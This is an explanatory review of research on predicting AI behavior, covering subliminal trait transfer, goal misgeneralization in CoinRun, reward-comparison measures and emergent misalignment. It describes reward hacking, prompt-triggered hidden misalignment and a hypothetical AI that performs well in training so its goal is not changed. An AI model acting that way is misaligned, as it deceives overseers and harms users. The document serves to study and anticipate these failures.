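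The researchers also found that three public Pythia models that were supposed to have new starting weights had actually begun training with the original ones. They had to train two replacements, so the 16 percent figure depends on very few models. The percentages also depend on which training settings the researchers tried, so they aren't the odds of transfer in practice. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came only after long fine-tuning that damaged the student's general language ability, though this was hardly a problem in OLMo.

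### Why larger models seem to disagree

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (June 2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues argue that an instruction such as "You love cats" works mostly by adding a certain direction to the model's internal activity, and that a student trained on that model's outputs learns to add a similar direction. On their account, subliminal learning fails between different models because each model represents cats in its own way.

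The researchers tested this on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a newer OLMo, each with about 7 billion weights. For ten preferences and emotions, they found the direction that an instruction adds in each model. They then checked whether adding that direction made the model better at predicting text that either model had written under such an instruction. The directions helped most reliably with a model's own text. Adding OLMo's directions made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. With two versions of OLMo, however, each version's own directions helped it predict the other's text.

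This suggests that Qwen and OLMo link preferences to different patterns of numbers, but it doesn't directly show that subliminal learning fails between them, because the cross-model test didn't train a student from one model on the other's numbers. The test could also easily have missed an effect as weak as the one Tang and colleagues found, a gain of a few points in a minority of runs.

Feng and colleagues fine-tuned two large models, Qwen and Meta's Llama, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on the same million number sequences, which Qwen had written while instructed to love cats. The Qwen students named the cat as their favorite animal in 57 to 80 percent of answers. The Llama students did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one seed, but smaller runs with two seeds showed the same gap. Large size therefore doesn't rule out transfer between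 unrelated models, though the effect is very small.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in method. Many studies fine-tune students by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to each weight matrix. The rank limits how many independent directions that addition can use. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect disappears under full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights. Feng and colleagues show that this depends on the amount of data. With 25,800 sequences, fully fine-tuned students named the cat 3 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for students trained with rank-1 LoRA. But given a million sequences from a teacher that favored owls, a fully fine-tuned student named the owl 86 percent of the time.

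A failure to find transfer with 10,000 sequences, the number Blank and colleagues gave their students, is therefore weak evidence that transfer can't happen. The studies differ in other ways too. Tang and colleagues used models that had not been trained as chatbots, gave the teacher its preference by fine-tuning it rather than instructing it, and chose versions of Pythia and OLMo that divide text into similar units. Any of these differences might have made transfer between models easier.

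Skills may pass between models less readily than preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports an experiment with a Qwen teacher that had learned to count letters. Training another copy of the same model on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised its counting accuracy by up to 32.5 percentage points. Nvidia's Nemotron model, trained on such answers, scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for a control. The experiment tested only this one pair of different models, both with 30 billion weights or more.

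### Good teachers and good students

Transfer is also easier when the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities, not just its text. In another experiment by Tang and colleagues, the student wrote ordinary text, and training moved its probabilities for each next word toward the teacher's. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including two versions of Qwen. Among small Pythia models, copies of the same model had no consistent advantage.

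But much of this transfer may not be hidden. The teacher's probabilities include one for "bear" at every position, so a student can learn the preference directly, whatever its origin. In a variant of the experiment that left out animal names, almost none of the preference transferred from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million.

Transfer also depends on direction. The 160-million-weight Pythia's preference transferred to every larger Pythia up to 2.8 billion weights, but little transferred from any of them to it. Most of the similarity measures discussed so far give two models the same score in either order, so those scores can't explain this difference.

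Tang and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the models developed during training. They took 13 snapshots of a Pythia model from the second half of its training, tried every combination of teacher and student, and repeated this for other Pythia models. They gave each snapshot one score as a teacher and another as a student. Multiplying the teacher's score by the student's, with a correction for how close the two snapshots were in training, accounted for about 95 to 98 percent of the variation in transfer. Transfer therefore depended mostly on how well each snapshot could teach or learn, rather than on how much the two resembled each other. But snapshots from a single training run are all closely related, so resemblance may matter more between models trained separately.

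### From further training to finished models

Subliminal learning concerns what a model acquires from training on another model's outputs. A developer who wants to know whether model B will act like model A in a new situation usually has two finished models, neither of which will train on the other's outputs. Even a strong subliminal learning result for copies of one base model doesn't answer that question. The hundred copies of BERT, for example, shared a base model but still diverged on HANS.

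The experiments do help answer the narrower question of whether making two models' outputs more alike on familiar inputs will also make them more alike on unfamiliar ones. There is some reason to expect this for copies of the same model, and much less for unrelated models. This may partly explain why imitating outputs didn't help in Yang and Park's study of city locations, where the models had different starting weights.

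A student may acquire a different preference from its teacher's even when the two share a base model. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher one of 30 favorite colors, animals or cities, then measured how much the student's probability of giving each of the 30 answers rose. In 75.3 percent of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. The gains were concentrated among related answers, so the teacher's preference predicted the kind of answer that would gain better than the exact answer. If the same holds for more serious traits, which Zhao and Zhong didn't test, a developer who checked a student only for its teacher's known fault might miss a related one.

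### Shared habits in using tools

*When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares 18 finished models from eight companies, acting as customer service agents for a simulated airline, shop and phone company. The agents work by calling tools, which are small programs that look up or change records. Successful agents have to make many of the same calls, so overlap in those calls isn't evidence of a common origin. Yang and colleagues therefore counted a tool as required if every model that completed a task had used it, and looked at optional tools separately. When a customer wanted to exchange an item, for example, Claude first searched for the account by email address, while GPT-5 started with name and zip code.

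The overall score averages how closely two agents match in their use of optional tools, the order of their calls (such as checking a record after changing it), and their reuse of earlier results. A pair of Claude models scored 87.2 percent and a pair of DeepSeek models 86.7 percent, while a pair with one model from each family scored 81.1 percent. The within-family average is 5.9 points higher, but the comparison uses only two pairs within families and one across them. Models from one company may share a base model, a corpus or later training, and the comparison can't show which of these matters.

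A fine-tuning experiment gives clearer evidence that models can acquire habits from other models' outputs. Yang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 200 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 handling such tasks. Its similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, whose records weren't used in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. The Qwen model had therefore acquired some of Claude's particular habits and hadn't merely become a better agent. However, the experiment trained only one model and tested it on tasks from the same benchmarks as its training records, so the result doesn't show that the habits would appear in a different kind of work.

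The researchers also suspect that Moonshot's Kimi-K2 inherited habits from Claude. The version that reasons at length before acting agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 82.6 percent of optional choices, slightly more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did (81.0 percent). This is weak evidence of inheritance by itself. The version without extended reasoning agreed on only 70.2 percent, less than GPT-5 (71.3 percent), so sharing a developer and a similar name did not guarantee similar choices.

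Kimi-K2's resemblance to Claude also depended on whether the models succeeded at the task. When both succeeded, their agreement on optional tools was 0.66, compared with 0.20 for GPT-5 and Claude. Yang and colleagues describe this pattern as stable, but on tasks where both models in a pair failed, Kimi-K2 agreed slightly more with GPT-5 (0.39) than with Claude (0.36). A developer would most want to know what an agent will do on tasks it fails, though these aren't necessarily unfamiliar tasks.

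## Shared goals

If two systems pursue the same goal, an observer may be able to use one's behavior to predict the other's, even in situations new to both. Suppose two taxi drivers both want to get their passengers to the airport. If the usual road closes, both will look for a detour, although neither has driven one before and they may choose different routes. Someone who knew only that both drivers had always taken the same road wouldn't know what to expect.

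Such a prediction needs more than a common goal. First, a goal has to describe the systems well. A driver who had only memorized a list of turns would be stuck at the barrier. The systems also need similar skills and beliefs, since a driver who wrongly thinks the old bridge is open will head for it. Finally, someone has to find out what the goals are. If the airport road also brings in the highest fare, the drivers' past behavior fits greed and helpfulness equally well.

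### Telling a goal from a routine

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a test for whether a goal describes a system's behavior. The test compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that a system took. Either the system is an "agent" that heads for some goal $R$, or it is a "device" that follows a fixed table of rules $d$, which links each observation to an action. Each explanation averages over many possibilities, weighted by their prior plausibility $\eta$:

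$$p_{agt}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{dev}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The system counts as goal-directed if the agent explanation usually makes its behavior more probable than the device explanation does. Langosco and colleagues tried this test on scripted paths through a 20-by-20 grid. One path led straight to the goal's old location after the goal had moved. The agent explanation made that path about 8 million times as probable as the device explanation did. Another path followed a memorized route wherever the two met and wandered at random elsewhere. The probability that an agent produced it was 7 percent.

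The first path is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new setting competently pursues a goal that fit the training rewards but was not the intended one. The second is a loss of competence. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and the plausibility of each goal is hard to judge in advance. For the trained agents in their other experiments, Langosco and colleagues therefore inferred goals from behavior less formally.

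### The agents that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and ends the level. Nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they tend to lead to reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. In the test levels, it was at a random reachable place.

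The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They sometimes collected it because it was in their way. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

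Agents trained with different random seeds behaved in the same way. They shared a goal that differed from their designers' goal, so an agent's behavior could be predicted well from another agent's behavior but poorly from the reward they had trained on.

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in three other games.

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
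| Maze with a yellow line | Reaching the yellow line earns the reward | The maze contains a red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Opening chests earns the reward, and there are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Usually collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the second maze, the training data don't determine which choice would be a mistake, since the gem matches the old target in color and the red line matches it in shape. In the third game, collecting keys was a useful step toward the reward in training, and the agent could pursue keys more often than chests. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt substitute goals like these when the substitutes are easier to learn than the intended goal.

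More varied training helped. When just 2 percent of the CoinRun training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin much more reliably. A replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), found that spreading the coins over the last 20 percent of each level was enough for the agent to pursue them anywhere. But in the maze with cheese, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. The amount of variety needed differs between tasks, and designers have to know which accidental pattern to break.

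### Measuring the distance between goals

Researchers who can write down two goals can compare them without training an agent. In reinforcement learning, a goal is usually a reward function $R(s,a,s')$, which gives the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is the total reward it collects, with rewards discounted by another factor of $\gamma$ at each step.

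Comparing the numbers in two reward functions directly doesn't show whether they favor the same behavior. Doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing any choices. Conversely, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward function with values very close to zero is numerically close to its negative, though the two favor opposite behavior.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, propose a measure called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which removes such irrelevant differences. One of them is potential shaping, a kind of hint that designers add to speed up learning. They give each state a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as its closeness to the goal, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step. Over $T$ steps, nearly all these additions cancel:

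$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term on the right shrinks to zero over time, and the second depends only on where the agent started, so shaping can't change which policy is best.

EPIC has three steps:

1. Remove any shaping. Let $m(x)$ be the average reward for taking a random action in state $x$ and landing in a random state, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over random states. Replace each reward function with $R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar m$. A potential added to $s$ or $s'$ changes the first term and the averages by opposite amounts.
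2. Compute the correlation $r$ between the two cleaned reward functions over a sample of moves. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward makes no difference.
3. Convert it into a distance, $D = \sqrt{(1-r)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent goals and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

Take one goal that rewards touching the coin and another that rewards touching the end of the level. Each reward depends only on the state reached, so the first step merely subtracts a constant, and $r$ is the ordinary correlation between touching the coin and touching the end. In the training levels these always happen together, so $r$ is 1 and the distance is 0. If the sample comes from levels where they are uncorrelated, $r$ is 0 and the distance is $\sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71. In between, suppose that 1 percent of the sampled states touch the coin, 1 percent touch the end, and half of each group are the same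 states. Then

$$r = \frac{0.005 - 0.01^2}{0.01 - 0.01^2} \approx 0.49, \qquad D \approx 0.50$$

The goals are the same in all three cases, but the distance depends on which states the researchers sample. They can include states that never occur in training, which is an advantage over watching an agent during training, but they have to think of the relevant states, such as those where the coin has been moved.

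### What a small distance guarantees

Regret is the reward lost by following one policy instead of the best available one. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the best policies for reward functions $A$ and $B$, and let $G_A$ be the return measured by $A$. Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16\,K\,\|R_A\|}{1-\gamma}\,D(R_A,R_B)$$

where $\|R_A\|$ is the overall size of the reward function. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and it covers only policies that are optimal for their own reward. It also assumes that no move is ever more than $K$ times as common under either policy as in the sample.

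$K$ plays the same role as $\kappa$ in Qiao and colleagues' theorem about models trained to imitate similar targets. The guarantee extends to a new environment if the sample covers every move that the policies might make there. But if the sample contains only levels with the coin at the end, no finite $K$ exists for levels with the coin elsewhere, and the theorem guarantees nothing there, even at a distance of 0. Even with full coverage, the limit may be too loose to be useful. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.99, $K$ is 20, and each move earns either 1 or -1, so that the size is at least 1. At a distance of 0.01, the theorem's limit on regret is at least 320, although regret can never exceed 200 in this case.

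Gleave and colleagues also tested EPIC in a maze where a moving point has to get around a wall to reach a target. They used several methods to learn reward functions for this task and measured each one's distance from the true reward, using moves from the original maze. They then trained new policies on each reward function, both in that maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives the distances for three samples of moves and the true return of the resulting policies, where numbers closer to zero are better.

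| Reward function | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert moves | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | -5.2 | -6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | -5.5 | -6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | -5.6 | -5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations (states only) | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | -27.3 | -22.7 |
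| Learned from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | -30.7 | -29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | -30.4 | -29.1 |

Distances measured in the original maze correctly separated the two learned reward functions that would work in the new maze from the two that wouldn't. However, the researchers trained a new policy in the new maze for each reward function. Policies trained in the original maze run into the moved wall there, whichever reward they learned from. The distances therefore predicted what a system with a given goal would do after training in the new maze, but not what a system trained only in the original maze would do there.

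Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to defeat their own method. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot, where it gives more reward than the real target does. The spot is far from the start and on the other side of the wall, so random moves rarely reach it, and an expert has no reason to go there. When compared on random moves alone or expert moves alone, Mirage seemed closer to the true reward than any learned reward function, yet policies trained on it did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned one. Only the mixture of random and expert moves revealed the difference, because it often got past the wall and then strayed from the target. An AI whose goal differs from the intended one only in rare situations poses the same difficulty.

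### How STARC improves on EPIC

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC measures regret against the wrong scale. Suppose a reward function gives a million points for teleporting, which is impossible, and at most one point for anything the agent can do. Losing one point could then mean losing all the reward the agent could get, but one point is tiny compared with the size of the reward function, on which EPIC's guarantee depends.

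EPIC can also assign a nonzero distance to goals that never lead to different choices. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward function that gives 10 points for the first state and none for the second has the same average reward as one that gives 5 points for either. The two functions rank all policies in the same order, but EPIC may treat them as different.

Their alternative, a family of measures called STARC (for standardized reward comparison), removes this difference as well as shaping. One version replaces each reward function with

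$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V(s) + \gamma V(S')\big]$$

where $S'$ is the state that follows, according to the environment's own probabilities, and $V$ is the expected return from a state under some fixed policy, such as moving at random. The measure then divides by the size of the result and takes the distance $d$.

Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the returns under two reward functions. If the second ranks policy $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

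$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$. This covers any two policies, so it applies even to systems that pursue their goals imperfectly. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower limit of the same form: some pair of policies loses at least a fixed multiple of the distance. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and the distance is 0 exactly when the two goals rank all policies alike.

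Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778, and that of the STARC version that measures size and distance the same way was 0.856. In a simulated robot arm, where they could only estimate the distances by sampling, their measure ranked five reward functions as they expected. But it gave two equivalent ones a distance of about 0.9 instead of 0, so such estimates are better for ranking goals than for confirming that two are the same.

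STARC depends on how the environment works, whereas Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC not to. A lower limit that holds in every environment requires some dependence, because where actions have no effect, the return is the same whichever goal a system pursues. In the original CoinRun levels, the STARC distance between the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end is correctly 0, because no policy there can do one without the other. Skalse and colleagues don't consider the dependence a serious limitation, because researchers can use the environment where the system will operate. This works if they know that environment, but a developer worried about unforeseen situations doesn't know it.

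### Inferring a goal from behavior

These measures compare reward functions that researchers can evaluate, but a trained agent doesn't come with one. Researchers can't simply substitute the reward used in training, as CoinRun shows, so they have to infer the agent's goal.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that behavior alone can't determine a goal. It describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$ that turns the reward function into a policy, $p(R) = \pi$. The planner includes all the person's mistakes and biases. Suppose someone loses every game of chess. They may want to win but play badly, or they may be losing on purpose. Any goal is compatible with any behavior, because there is always a planner that produces that behavior whatever the goal is.

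A natural reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Since any such pair is enough to work out the person's policy, no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But the following explanations are hardly any longer than the policy:

- The person has no preferences, and the planner always produces this policy.
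- The person gets a reward for doing exactly what they do in each situation, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Simplicity also can't separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. If we reverse the person's goal and add an instruction to the planner that reverses it back, the behavior is the same and the program is only slightly longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, less formally, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the three silly ones, because it has to specify human biases in detail. These results depend on the programming language, but they hold for any language that can briefly express operations such as reversing a goal.

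The result does limited damage to prediction, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, which leaves nothing about their behavior to predict. The ambiguity about goals matters when competence changes. Chess lessons will help a player who wants to win do so more often, but will help one who wants to lose do so faster. Similarly, the CoinRun agent might want to reach the end of the level, or it might want the coin but recognize it only next to a wall. Better vision would fix its behavior only in the second case.

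One solution is to assume something about how the system plans. A common assumption is noisy rationality, in which a person makes random mistakes but chooses each option with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{value})$, so better options are chosen more often. This rules out the chess player who is trying to win but always loses. However, under this assumption, a mistake that people make repeatedly looks like something they want. Other researchers have modeled particular biases, such as impatience. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Such assumptions may or may not hold for an AI.

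Observing a system in varied environments helps with a different ambiguity. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A is out of reach, it goes to C instead of B. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that observing optimal behavior under every possible set of environmental rules would resolve this ambiguity, except for differences such as scale that don't affect choices. But real systems aren't optimal, and developers can't safely offer a powerful AI every option to see which it takes.

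Researchers can also examine a system's internals, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can't do. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents have a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which chooses moves. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. This pattern was a sign that the agent had learned the wrong goal.

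The critic still did not reliably predict exactly what the agent would do. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed them should have stopped there. Instead, the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Two parts of one agent, trained together on the same reward, had learned different substitutes for the coin. Access to an agent's internals therefore helps predict its behavior only if researchers know which part controls that behavior.

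### Many motives for the same training behavior

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* discusses the same problem in highly capable AI. It starts from the principle that training favors motives that lead to behavior that gets those motives selected. An AI could earn high reward in training whether it wants reward for its own sake, has a collection of habits that depend on context, or has an almost arbitrary long-term goal. For example, an AI with a long-term goal unrelated to its tasks might do them well so that training doesn't change the goal.

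A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that nearly identical behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in use, depending on the motive behind it. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out an important influence, the way an AI's reflection on its motives may change them.

### The same flawed code for different reasons

The context in which a language model learns a behavior can change how it acts elsewhere. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, and didn't find it in a model trained on similar code when the user had asked for the flaws for educational purposes. One interpretation is that the first model learned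 to play an assistant who harms users, while the second learned to play one who helps them.

This contrast isn't always clear. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly the largest. Another study found misalignment rates well under 1 percent, and its educational version was still significantly more misaligned than the original model. In the paper's own experiments, neither version was consistently worse.

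Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into a method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They begin every training example with an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and remove the instruction when they use the model. In one test, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" later answered in English, but still often in capitals.

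They also fine-tuned models on insecure code, on examples of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored), and on odd tastes in art and music. All three led to emergent misalignment. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced it in each case. Models trained with this instruction still kept the narrow behavior they had learned, even when the instruction was removed. Two models can therefore both write insecure code when asked for code, while only one gives malicious answers to unrelated questions.

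Tan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes a model's general character only as much as needed to make the training answers likely. If an instruction already makes harmful answers likely, training needs to change less. In further tests that support this, an instruction that described the code's subtle errors worked, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention them did not. In a concurrent paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues report that instructions work better the more strongly they bring out the unwanted behavior before training.

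MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic had used inoculation prompting in production training, where a model can earn reward by hacking its coding tasks. An inoculation prompt for such tasks might tell the model that reward hacking is allowed. If the model then hacks, it learns to do something permitted instead of learning to cheat.

### Goals that depend on the prompt

Inoculation seems to confine the unwanted behavior to certain contexts more than it removes it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the educational version of the insecure code. The model seemed safe on standard questions but gave misaligned answers at a significant rate when the questions contained cues from the training prompts. Inoculated models also became misaligned under harmless instructions that resembled the inoculation prompt in form,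 and even under ones with the opposite meaning. Tan and colleagues had already found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back the misalignment.

Adding good data had a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. But when it was instructed to write its answers as Python strings, 25 percent were misaligned. With the same instruction, a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code still gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time.

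In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found context-dependent misalignment in a model after further training meant to make it safe.

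Two models could seem to share a goal in every standard test even if one of them acts on a different goal whenever a prompt mentions fish. A single goal describes that model badly. Inoculation still helps because it often removes misalignment from ordinary conversations and makes it rarer even when prompts contain the cues that trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues found that the remaining misalignment was usually lower when the model trained on its own answers or when the training answers included reasoning, but neither eliminated it.

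The triggers can be hard to guess from their meaning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers inoculated a model with an invented word at an earlier stage of training. Every instruction they tested that contained the word made the model more misaligned. Instructions that negated the inoculation prompt, or replaced the word with English synonyms, often did too, though the strength of the effect varied widely between random seeds.

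Comparing internal representations may help find the triggers. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, on harmful advice about subjects such as medicine and finance. They inoculated the models with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then tested them with many others. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time on average with no instruction, and 48.1 percent of the time with the original inoculation instruction.

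For each instruction, the researchers recorded the model's representation just before it began to answer and compared it with the average representation of the inoculated training examples. They used different questions for this than for measuring behavior. The more similar the two representations were, the more misalignment the instruction brought back, with rank correlations of 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The similarity of the instructions' texts, as judged by a separate model, had weaker correlations of 0.67 and 0.51.

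The gap was wider when the researchers used inoculation to suppress writing in capitals. The similarity of representations then gave correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, but the similarity of the texts gave slightly negative ones, presumably because an instruction not to use capitals reads much like one to use them. A developer who knows the inoculation prompt could use this method to decide which prompts to test first. Kwon and colleagues tested only one family of models and two behaviors, and they didn't alter the representations to see whether the behavior would change.

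## Human-like concepts as a guide to how an AI will act

People often predict one another well without measuring anything. Someone who hears that a neighbor is saving for a house can guess many of the neighbor's choices, because both have similar ideas of what a house is and why people want one. If AIs shared enough of our concepts, we might be able to predict them in the same way, even in untested situations. This would require an AI to divide the world into roughly the same kinds of things as people do, and to act on those divisions.

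### Do capable networks converge on one picture of the world?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks grow larger and train on more data, they converge on a common representation of the world, whether they learn from text, images or sound. If the hypothesis is true, and if human brains are subject to the same pressures, capable AIs should develop concepts much like ours.

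The main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The researchers gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models. They measured mutual nearest neighbors, comparing each image's ten closest images with its caption's ten closest captions. Language models that were better at language tasks shared more neighbors with the vision models.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the size of the networks can produce such a trend under some measures. CKA between two unrelated representations isn't zero, and it rises with the number of units. If two networks each have $d$ units that vary independently and at random, and a researcher compares them on $n$ inputs, the expected CKA is roughly

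$$\frac{d/n}{1+d/n}$$

With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.11 for networks with 128 units and 0.89 for networks with 8,192. The units of real networks are correlated, which usually makes the effect smaller. Depth adds to the problem, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. This gives 144 chances of a high score for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models.

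To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, and repeat the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They find the score $\tau$ that only 5 percent of the shuffled comparisons exceed, then rescale the real score $s$:

$$s_{cal} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

If the real score is 0.6 and $\tau$ is 0.5, the calibrated score is 0.2.

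Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mutual nearest neighbors it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models' representations are becoming more alike in which things are close to each other, but not in how close those things are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. However, a correlation of 0.45 is still a weak trend, so their results don't rule out some convergence in the overall arrangement.

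### A million more pictures

Even the agreement about neighbors depends on how many items the researchers compare. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out that among only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbors of a picture of a car may be the few other vehicles in the set. Vision and language models will then agree, because the set contains nothing closer. In a set of millions, their nearest neighbors may reasonably differ. The vision model's may be a car photographed from the same angle, and the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car.

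The share of neighbors that one vision model and one language model had in common fell from 13.5 percent with 1,024 items to 0.8 percent with 15 million. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two language models, still shared between 35 and 62 percent of their neighbors in the larger sets. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1 percent of items as neighbors, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable as the set grew. The original test used ten neighbors out of 1,024 items, which is also about 1 percent, so it measured only coarse agreement.

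The advantage of stronger language models also depended on this choice. With a million items, it disappeared for lists of ten items and returned for lists of 1 percent of the items. Newer language models didn't continue the original trend either. When the researchers ranked 55 models by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the recent models' similarity to the vision model didn't rise above the level the earlier trend had reached. The trend partly continued when they used tests closer to ordinary text prediction.

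Missing detail in captions does not seem to fully explain why vision and language models disagree. When Koepke and colleagues wrote much longer captions for ImageNet photographs, agreement stopped improving at between 100 and 250 words. Measured by RSA, the agreement between vision and language was then only 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between two vision models. Measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the largest components of a representation, it was 83 to 92 percent. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

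Later papers mostly dispute what should count as convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that agreement about which items are related extends beyond local neighborhoods, but weakens as the measure requires distances to match. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the rival hypotheses use standards of different strictness, and that Huh and colleagues claimed agreement by one of the strictest standards but supported the claim with one of the weakest. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that some of the alignment may reflect chance correlations rather than a common grasp of reality.

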